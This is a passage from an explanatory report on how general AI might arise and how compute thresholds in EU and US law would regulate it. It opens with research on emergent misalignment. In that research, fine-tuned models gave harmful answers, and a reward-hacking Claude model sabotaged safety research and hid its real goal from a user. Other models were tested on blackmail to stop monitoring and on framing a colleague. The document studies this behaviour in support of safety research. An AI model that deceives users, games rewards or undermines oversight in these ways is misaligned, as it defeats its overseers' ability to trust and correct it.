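in which nearly all the amounts aᵢ are zero for any one token. Researchers can often work out what a direction represents by reading the texts for which its amount is large. Wang and colleagues had 2.1 million directions. They picked 1,000 whose amounts had risen after the harmful fine-tuning, and tested each by adding a multiple of it to h while the model was answering.

One direction was named the "toxic persona" because it was most active on lines spoken by morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model's answers misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several other influential directions were related to sarcasm. The written reasoning of o3-mini sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona".

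In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar directions in four open models. Strengthening a single direction produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these directions and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Evans explains the spread by which kind of assistant best fits the training examples. Suppose, using invented figures, that before fine-tuning the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to an assistant that is malicious in general, and 1 in 1,000,000 to one that sabotages Python code but is otherwise kind and honest. Both would be equally likely to write the insecure code, so after 6,000 examples of it, the generally malicious assistant is still 1,000 times more probable than the one that only sabotages code. If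 the users had asked for insecure code, an ordinary helpful assistant would have written it too, so the examples would not have pushed the model away from that assistant.

This account fits the control groups well, but Evans does not think it is complete. Neural networks can learn very specific habits, and a model that had simply become a villain would give bad answers far more than a fifth of the time. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* provides some direct evidence for the account. It found that a model can learn the bad behaviour without it spreading, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient.

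### How easily the effect goes away

Wang and colleagues reversed most of the damage with little further training. They trained the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and after about 120 examples only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original data, brought the rate down to 0.5 per cent. On a wider set of tests, though, some bad behaviours remained slightly above their original level.

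*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similarly quick recovery to the one achieved with 120 examples, but traced most of it to a difference in length between the aligned and misaligned replies. Once the researchers removed that difference, they could move models back and forth between misalignment and alignment repeatedly. They concluded that the effect was brittle and that small features of the data could mislead people about how permanent it was.

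Apparent recovery can also be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the effect behind contextual triggers, so that a model passes the standard questions but misbehaves in some other setting. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that such remedies do reduce misalignment, but that even harmless prompts can trigger what remains.

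Wang and colleagues' internal measurements may give earlier warning of misalignment than questioning the model does. They trained models on 6,000 examples and varied the share that were incorrect. Misaligned answers appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or three quarters of the code was insecure. The toxic persona direction was already clearly more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, while the model's misalignment score was still zero.

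### Misalignment from learning to cheat

No company would deliberately train a product on thousands of undisclosed security flaws, so *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) tested something closer to ordinary practice. According to Evans, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a Claude model with the reinforcement learning that the company uses to improve programming. Some of the tasks had a loophole that let the model score well without doing the work. Using such a loophole is called reward hacking.

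As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave outside these tasks. When the researchers had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. When a user asked about its goals, it wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was reward and that people would not like this, then told the user that it aimed to be helpful. This behaviour is more worrying than the insecure-code results, because Betley and colleagues saw no consistent goal behind their models' harmful answers.

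The set-up was still partly artificial, since the model's instructions contained hints about the loopholes. Wang and colleagues had also found a milder effect when they trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks. The model scored 0 per cent on their main misalignment test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the Anthropic result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems, with the tests altered so that correct solutions would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing the expected answers directly into the code. After 24 training steps it cheated almost every time. They then tested for other misbehaviour, such as blackmailing someone to stop a new monitoring system, or framing a colleague for a regulatory offence to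 expand its own role. Models that had learned to cheat did this more than models trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed.

Anthropic's most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable. Jose and Stastny's version included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model cheated just as it had without the sentence, but it scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. The result resembles the control in which users asked for insecure code, since in both cases the context made the behaviour look innocent.

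The remedy may not work everywhere. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same message beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. In interviews and debates the model then spoke well of reward hacking. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. A regulator who had questioned the model before the last stage of training would have expected the documents to lower its scores.

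### What a rule about narrow training would miss

An official reading the plans for these experiments would have found narrow purposes, such as writing code or giving advice about cars. The official could have reliably predicted what AlphaZero would do from its purpose, because its training started from random parameters. A network trained from scratch on 6,000 pieces of insecure code could not have given marriage advice, but GPT-4o could after being fine-tuned on that code, because it was already general. A treaty that exempts narrow applications therefore needs to base the exemption on the starting model as well as the purpose of the new training.

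Tracking compute would not provide a warning either. If each of the 6,000 examples had 500 tokens, fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on them would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. One draft treaty would begin monitoring at 10²² FLOP, roughly 17,000 times as much.

Checking the data would catch some cases, but OpenAI's automatic screening did not flag Betley and colleagues' datasets as malicious. In another experiment, Evans's team trained a model on 90 harmless facts about a person's tastes and life, all true of Hitler, and the model began to identify as him. The interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, points out that this data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit.

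Fine-tuning made the models in these experiments behave worse without making them more general, so the results don't show that it leads to general systems. Most fine-tuning does no such harm, and a ban on it would produce an enormous number of false positives. A more proportionate rule would require developers to retest a general model after each round of training, on subjects unrelated to that training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately in eight models and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently, which is a reason not to rely on one overall score. The tests would also have to vary the format of the questions, because format greatly affected how the insecure-code models behaved.

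Such a rule would have to cover models that a company never releases. Evans describes models that Anthropic trained to answer every request, however harmful, so that staff could measure what a model could do without safeguards. The models also turned out to have some malicious tendencies that nobody had intended, and Anthropic had been using the models in its development work without knowing about these tendencies.

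## The dispute over which research trend is the dangerous one

Retesting general models after each round of training makes sense if dangerous systems will be descendants of today's models. Researchers disagree about whether they will be, and each position implies a different ban. Some expect the danger to come from ever larger language models, and others from agents that learn by acting or from AI systems that do AI research. A few expect it to come from a method that nobody has invented yet, and there is also an argument that the danger doesn't require any single system to be general.

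### Larger language models

The case for watching language models rests mostly on their record. Since GPT-2, developers have made them more capable by using more compute and data, without a theory of intelligence and often without knowing which abilities would appear. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is one of the best-known people who have long expected this to continue. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) guesses that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence, a view he does not share. He says many of them readily agree that methods might change, but then answer every other question as if they won't.

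*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much training compute raises capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. A model's index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so a tenfold increase adds about 15 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

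A method that halves the compute needed has the same effect as doubling the compute. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and on one estimate methods have become three times as efficient each year. At those rates, compute adds about 10 points a year and better methods add about 7. A ban that froze training compute would then remove somewhat more than half of the yearly gain.

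A ban on large training runs might also reduce the gains from better methods. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that better methods have helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite this work, illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is the efficiency of the methods and T is training compute. If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further does not increase C. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because companies kept making the runs larger. If a ban kept runs small, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that suit small ones.

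The main doubt about scaling is whether there is enough data. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), developers have already exhausted the human-made data available online. If scaling is enough anyway, the first sign should be a larger model, trained in the usual way, that succeeds at tasks it wasn't trained for. GPT-2's French was a small example. But companies now change the data, the later training and the surrounding software along with the model's size, so outsiders can seldom tell which change caused an improvement.

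### Agents that learn from experience

David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they grant that language models have reached "a sweeping level of generality". But a model that learns to reproduce human writing has no obvious way to discover what nobody has written. Silver and Sutton expect the next agents to become superhuman by learning mostly from the results of their own actions.

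Today's chatbots mostly handle short, separate exchanges. Silver and Sutton want an agent to act and learn in one continuous stream for months or years. Its reward would come from something measurable in the world, such as a user's resting heart rate, rather than a person's opinion of its answers. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs.

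The Decoder connects this view with a 2019 essay in which Sutton argued that the biggest advances in AI had come from methods that use massive compute and little built-in human knowledge. Supporters of larger language models cite the same essay, so it does little to settle the dispute. Models such as DeepSeek-R1, which became much better at mathematics through reinforcement learning, are better evidence. Anthropic's experiment with reward hacking also links this kind of training to unintended goals.

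But R1 started from a model that had learned from human text, and AlphaProof needed a program that could check a proof with certainty. Most jobs have no such check. An agent might produce 100,000 tokens during a five-hour task and receive a single score for all of them, whereas training on the same amount of ordinary text would provide a correction for every token. If the score is a company's profit, it may also take a year to arrive. Silver and Sutton see some safety in this delay, because agents that must wait for results in the physical world may improve more slowly. They also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

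Investors have taken the idea seriously. *Era of Experience* (2026) reports that Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company with around a billion dollars in initial funding.

If Silver and Sutton are right, an early sign would be an agent that keeps getting better at an unfamiliar job after its release, without new training data from its developer. A ban could prohibit models whose parameters keep changing after release, and inspectors could check this fairly easily by comparing copies of the parameters from different dates. However, an agent can also learn without changing its parameters, by writing notes and reading them later. A ban on reinforcement learning for tasks above a certain length would have a similar gap, because a developer could split a long task into short ones.

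### AI that does AI research

Programming and machine-learning experiments suit reinforcement learning unusually well because computers can check many of the results. They also produce better AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that a system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

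Cunningham and colleagues collect several figures that the laboratories published about themselves in 2026:

| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Staff's own estimates of how much Claude increased their productivity | About 4 times |
| Anthropic | How often the model made better research decisions than human researchers | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025 |
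| OpenAI | Share of research compute used to run coding models internally | Grew 100-fold in about six months, as reported in July 2026 |

None of these figures measures how much faster the models improve. Engineers can merge more code without having better ideas, and OpenAI's figure measures how much compute the company devoted to coding models, not what the company gained as a result. People also misjudge their own speed. In an influential 2025 experiment, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed they had worked faster.

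Cunningham and colleagues ask when the process would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed the same. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (research gained per point of capability) × (capability gained from better methods) > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because the efficiency of methods and total research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the capability gained from better methods, they use 6.5, the same figure as for compute. Each extra point on the capabilities index would therefore have to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

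To estimate the actual gain, they assume Anthropic's fourfold increase is accurate and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so each point added about 9 per cent. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold increase. They think even fourfold is very likely too high, so they conclude that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining over that period.

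This conclusion could easily change. The 9 per cent is an average, and Cunningham's team believes that the gain per point is rising. If productivity had grown only 1.5-fold by the halfway mark, the first eight points would have added about 5 per cent each and the last eight about 13 per cent each, which is close to the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that methods become ten times as efficient each year. Using that estimate, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below their 9 per cent average. But research effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold, as OpenAI's figure suggests, and that would raise the threshold.

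Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not lead to general systems. AI could get much better at work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, but improve little at judgement or at learning in unfamiliar settings. Progress may also come in spurts. If two necessary steps each use half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them by a factor of 100, the total falls only to 50.5 per cent, and further work on that step saves almost nothing.

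Two newer papers raise similar cautions in more general terms. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay before a better system makes research more productive, and the growing difficulty of each further improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) argues that positive feedback need not produce runaway growth, because energy, hardware, the pace of experiments and human decisions may limit it.

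Forecasters have mostly been cautious as well. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent, but the groups are too small for the difference to mean much.

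Regulators would want to know whether each new model speeds up research more than the last. They can't find out from outside, because companies publish almost nothing about how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running models. Reports of large training runs would be a poor substitute, since by one estimate only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs.

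A ban would have to restrict the use of AI in developing AI. Taken literally, that would stop a programmer at an AI company from using autocomplete. Restricting only research without human involvement would be too narrow. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the feedback can be strong even when people do a substantial part of the work, as long as they evaluate and use the AI's contributions efficiently.

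### A new method that needs little compute

Byrnes thinks most of this debate is about the wrong kind of system. He doesn't expect language models to reach superintelligence, whatever training or software developers add to them. He cites the human brain as evidence that something better is possible. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with one brain design, which is simple enough for a rather small genome to specify and needs no redesign when a person takes up a new trade. He attributes most of this ability to the cortex, which he regards as essentially one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how those units work, but he argues that none is both correct and complete, because a simulation based on such a theory could do what the cortex does, and no simulation comes close.

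Byrnes guesses that someone could train such a system from scratch on roughly one consumer graphics card, with less than a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of the compute used for PaLM, a 2022 language model, is about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a quarter of the level at which one draft treaty would begin monitoring. He expects tens of thousands of organisations and individuals to be able to train such a system once the method is known.

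Byrnes also expects very little warning. He thinks that once the method produces anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further work, and at most about two calendar years. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates what people have written, but then has trouble going further. A system that has to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did, looks useless for a long time. He argues that by the time such a system matches a skilled human, it needs only a little more work to go far beyond that level.

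The brain shows that a general learner can be much more efficient than today's models, but not that anyone will find the algorithm soon or that the last steps will be short. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, though he names a few inventions, such as wheels on suitcases, that could have come many years earlier. Critics reply that the cortex may do roughly what existing neural networks do. They add that several newer designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that design is not what limits AI. They also expect a poor version of any new method to appear before a good one, which would give people some time. The estimates of one graphics card and 30 person-years, the second of which he qualifies with "I dunno", depend on Byrnes's own judgement of how the brain works.

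Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also expects language models to fall short. In September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy reported that he called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He wants AI systems to learn a world model, a network that predicts in abstract form what will happen next. If a cup were sliding off a table, the network would predict that the cup will fall and probably break, but not where each shard will land. The system would choose between actions by comparing their predicted results.

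LeCun is trying to build such systems, and he has dismissed warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. Byrnes hopes that attempts to copy the brain's algorithm keep failing until someone has a much better plan for making the result safe. Language models' rising scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning in unfamiliar settings, are some evidence against both men's views. But the test's games are much easier than Byrnes's example of what language models cannot do, which is to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help.

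A ban based on his view would have to cover researchers who test new learning algorithms on toy problems and post the results online. He thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate this that discussing it is a waste of time, although one draft treaty covers more than language models. Inspecting large data centres would help only slightly. He also worries that campaigns against language models help the research he fears most, because people trying to replace language models can truthfully say that they dislike them too.

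### Many services instead of one system

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that AI could become general in the way that a large company is. A company can design aircraft, fight lawsuits and run a canteen, although no employee can do all three. Developers would keep adding AI services, each with its own task, until together the services could do almost anything people wanted. One of those services would develop new services, so the collection could improve without containing any system that modified itself. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services". In a talk at EA Global (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" conveys the same breadth as "general" in AGI, without implying an agent. Agents would be among the products of such a system, but progress would not depend on them.

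An inspector could examine each of these services and correctly find it narrow. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that AGI may first appear as such a patchwork, made of agents that have complementary skills but individually fall short of general intelligence. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of groups of agents. In the model, an operator can produce system-wide coordination only by improving how the agents exchange messages and divide up work. The agents themselves don't change, so tests of individual agents would miss the new coordination. The quality of the agents still matters, because "crude agents sustain a coder and a reviewer, not an organization".

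Drexler's forecast has a mixed record. OpenAI announced GPT-2 a month after his report came out. He later wrote that he had imagined specialised systems, whereas a single language model turned out to translate, summarise and write code. He still thought his overall picture fitted, because companies adapt these models to particular tasks, but he conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. He had also argued that such agents would offer little that services could not, but companies are building them anyway. The groups of agents people now assemble are mostly copies of general models, so a general system made only of narrow parts remains hypothetical.

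The warning sign would be a group of agents that completes projects none of its members could complete alone. To prevent this, a ban would have to limit how many agents may work together, or restrict the software that passes messages and assigns tasks. Ordinary business systems use much the same software, so this is probably the hardest of the five bans to write without stopping a lot of harmless work.

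### What the surveys asked

People who doubt that language models will become general often cite a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). About 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. TechSpot described the question more narrowly, as one about adding computing power and data to current models, but "current AI approaches" could also include reinforcement learning and search. Someone who expected AGI from a language model with a better memory could have answered "unlikely", and so could someone who shared Byrnes's view. The result therefore gives little support to any particular alternative.

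About half of the survey's 475 respondents were North American. Most (67 per cent) worked in universities and, as van der Weij notes, only 19 per cent worked in companies. The survey is therefore a better guide to academic opinion than to the views of people who train the largest models.

The Decoder lists some of the weaknesses that AAAI's researchers saw in current systems, including poor long-term planning and an inability to learn continuously. Since then, the length of task that models can complete has doubled every few months, so long-term planning looks less like a fixed limit. The claim about continuous learning has held up better, at least through 2025, when GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories.

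The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel that had over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public when it was introduced. In April and May 2026 the institute asked about AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that they do, the median expert expected this agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition is so demanding that a system could matter for alignment many years before it met it.

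In an earlier question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best description of the world at the end of 2030. Readers objected that this percentage differs from the probability of each scenario. Someone certain that the panel would split 70 to 30 in favour of "moderate" would answer 30 per cent for "rapid" while giving it no chance of winning the vote. The institute revised its report. Critics also complained that even the slow scenario described systems close to AGI, so a panellist who expected less had no suitable choice.

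*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. That is a reason to take dates earlier than 2050 seriously. But the results don't show which research trend caused the progress, because companies have been enlarging their models, training them by reinforcement learning and using them in research at the same time.

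### Disagreements about facts and about words

Observation could settle several of these disputes. Developers will find out whether larger models keep improving as human text runs out, and companies could measure how much each new model adds to their research. Other disputes are about what words mean. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some people call any technology that contributes to its own improvement "recursive self-improvement", while others reserve the term for a fully automated process. It began long ago under the first definition but had not yet begun under the second, so people who agree about what happens in the laboratories can still disagree about whether it has started.

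Suppose that in 2029 a company releases a transformer trained on human text and then, for months, by reinforcement learning. Earlier models did most of the design work, and the product runs as a thousand specialised copies. Amodei could call it a larger language model, Silver and Sutton an agent that learned from experience, and Drexler a set of services, though they might agree on every measurement of it. If it were superintelligent, Byrnes would have been wrong about a fact, because he has specifically ruled out that language models with added reinforcement learning and software could become superintelligent.

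Someone drafting a ban can ignore the argument over what to call that system, since a limit on large training runs would probably cover it anyway. The question of how much compute a general system needs is much harder to ignore. If a method exists that needs only 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a ban that relies on compute thresholds will not cover it, and measurements of language models cannot rule out such a method.

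| Dangerous trend | Who expects it | Main evidence for | Main doubt | Likely first sign | What a ban would target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger language models | Amodei and, by Byrnes's guess, most safety researchers | Capability has risen steadily with compute | Human text may be running out | Larger models succeed at work nobody trained them for | Large training runs |
| Agents that learn from experience | Silver and Sutton | Reinforcement learning passed human level in games and improved language models | Most jobs give slow or unclear rewards | Agents keep improving at unfamiliar jobs after release | Reinforcement learning on long tasks, and models that change after release |
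| AI that does AI research | Good and Clark | Laboratories report large gains in productivity | Estimated gain of 9% per point is below the 15% threshold | Each new model speeds up research more than the last | Use of AI to develop AI |
| A new method that needs little compute | Byrnes; LeCun also expects a new method, but not the danger | The human brain learns far more economically than language models | Nobody has found the method | Perhaps only toy demonstrations | Research on learning algorithms and its publication |
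| Many services, with no single trend | Drexler | Organisations can do more than any of their members | Most groups of agents so far consist of general models | Groups complete projects that no member could | Software that coordinates AI systems |

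## Training compute as the legal line in Europe and the United States

Limiting large training runs appeals to legislators partly because it does not require them to decide which theory of dangerous AI is right. The laws now in force in Europe and the United States use training compute to decide which developers must test a model, report on it or protect it from theft, but they do not ban large runs. They are still useful evidence about bans, because officials applying them have had to settle what counts as compute, and developers have produced models above and below the thresholds.

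### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the fullest defence of using training compute as the legal line. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, and must do so anyway to book the chips. An NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take 50,000 of them more than ten weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A company that rents out the chips can confirm the total without seeing the developer's code or data.

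The cost of training also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting chips cost about $7 million for a training run of 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for one of 10²⁶, assuming an optimistic price and excluding staff and earlier experiments. A high threshold therefore exempts universities and small companies.

Training compute is less closely linked to danger. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Heim and Koessler accept that none of these three correlations is perfect, and they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". If each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected the quantities, the correlation between compute and risk in a simple linear model would be 0.8³, or about 0.5.

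They still prefer compute to the alternatives for a first decision. Testing a model's abilities gives a better idea of the risk, but it can't be done until the model exists. Developers can also choose favourable tests or train a model to do badly on the tests. By contrast, developers who cut compute without changing their methods normally get a weaker model.

### How the European Union decides what is general

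The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by what it can do. The model must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. That exclusion is reasonable in a law about products, but a ban on development would have to cover those models.

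A developer cannot easily tell from this definition whether a planned model qualifies. The European Commission concluded in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it could not list the abilities and tasks that make a model general, so it adopted an indicator instead. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from a written prompt. The Commission included text and speech because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

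The threshold comes from the Act's preamble, which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size. One had 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, so the rule C ≈ 6ND gives 6 × 1.7 × 10⁹ × 3.6 × 10¹³, or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The eight estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so one of the models used to justify the threshold falls below it.

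The draft had proposed 10²² FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. Several of the draft's example models had used less than 10²³ FLOP, but the Commission dropped them because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. So it raised the line tenfold because of who had trained the models, without finding that they were less general than it had thought.

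The indicator can be wrong in either direction, and the Commission allows for exceptions in both. Its examples show how it would treat several kinds of model:

| What the model does | Training compute in FLOP | Meets the indicator | Commission's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates text after training on broad internet data | 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably general-purpose |
| Generates text but can do only a few tasks | 10²² | No | Not general-purpose |
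| Transcribes speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | Not general-purpose |
| Composes music with lyrics | 10²⁴ | Yes | Not general-purpose |
| Plays chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No | Not general-purpose |
| Models the weather | 10²⁴ | No | Not general-purpose |

The condition about output would have separated GPT-3 from AlphaGo Zero, which a compute threshold alone could not do. But the Commission chose this condition in 2025, when it was already clear that language models had become general. A drafter in 2017 would have had much less reason to single out language, and might have included game playing as well.

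The speech transcriber is a harder case. It meets both parts of the indicator, and the Commission excludes it only because transcribing is all it can do. To apply that exception, someone has to judge how general the model is, a judgment the indicator was meant to avoid. A mistake matters little under these rules, since the developer of an ordinary general-purpose model mainly has to document it, publish a summary of the training data and respect copyright. Under a ban, a company would want to know whether its model was exempt before spending several hundred thousand dollars on training, and an official would have only the company's word that the model would stay narrow.

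### The higher European line

The Act places heavier duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm on a large scale from the most advanced models. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 51* still gives that figure and refers readers to guidance on the "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to the Act.

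A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the line, which may be before training begins. The Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. A company could therefore honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that used 1.1 × 10²⁵. An error of this size hardly matters for a reporting duty, but a prosecutor enforcing a ban would need a narrower margin, or a rule about who gets the benefit of the doubt.

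The Commission also counts different operations for each line. For 10²³ it counts only those that contribute directly to updating the parameters, while for 10²⁵ it adds other work intended to make the model more capable, such as generating private training data. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts towards 10²⁵. The two estimates for AlphaGo Zero probably differ in the same way, with only one including self-play. The broader count suits reinforcement learning better, because a model trained that way has to generate many answers before the good ones can be rewarded.

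A model that crosses the line is only presumed to be among the most advanced. Its developer can argue otherwise, but it has to supply the evidence and comply with the duties in the meantime. It cannot rebut the presumption by citing its safety measures, because the Commission assesses the model's risk without them.

The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the annex of criteria for these decisions. The first criteria are the number of parameters, the training data and the compute. As Heim and Koessler explain, others include the model's capabilities and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have wide reach if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A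 developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

Designation could correct many false negatives, but only if officials notice the model. They would usually be assessing a model that already exists, since nobody can count the users of a planned one. The standard also changes over time, because a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds "the most advanced models". A model that qualified in 2026 may no longer qualify in 2029, when better ones exist, although it could do as much damage as before. A ban would need a fixed level of danger, unless its drafters were confident that society would adapt in the meantime.

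### The American line at 10²⁶

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the models' parameters and what they found when they tried to make the models misbehave. As of July 2024 no company had officially reported a model that large. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

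The order set a lower line, 10²³ operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as protein sequences. Specialised biological models generally need far less compute than general-purpose ones. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate of about a hundredth as much. Hooker (2024) reports in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded the line by a factor of six, and that several others were within a factor of ten of it. She saw no clear sign that these models were more dangerous than their predecessors.

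The word "primarily" also created a gap. A developer could keep biological sequences below half of the training data and be subject only to the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. Hooker gives the example of Galactica, a science model with 120 billion parameters that could work with biological sequences but probably fell outside the definition. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds in general, but they were unsure whether the biological threshold made sense, because researchers had little evidence that biological models improve predictably with scale.

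California's SB 53, a law on frontier models that took effect in January 2026, also applies only to general models. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for generality and adaptable to many tasks, so a very large weather model would be exempt. Developers must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

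New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also required the training compute to have cost more than $100 million. It separately covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law.

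| Rule | Line in operations | What follows for the developer | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10²³, plus type of output | Documentation and copyright duties | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Evaluation, risk reduction and security | In force |
| US executive order, general | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | Revoked |
| US executive order, biological data | 10²³ | Reports to the government | Revoked |
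| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Incident reports and, for large companies, a published plan | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Safety and reporting duties | From January 2027 |

### Small models that do the work of large ones

Rules based on training compute can exempt large narrow models by adding a condition about generality, as the European and Californian rules do. A capable model that took little compute to train is a bigger problem, because it would fall below the threshold.

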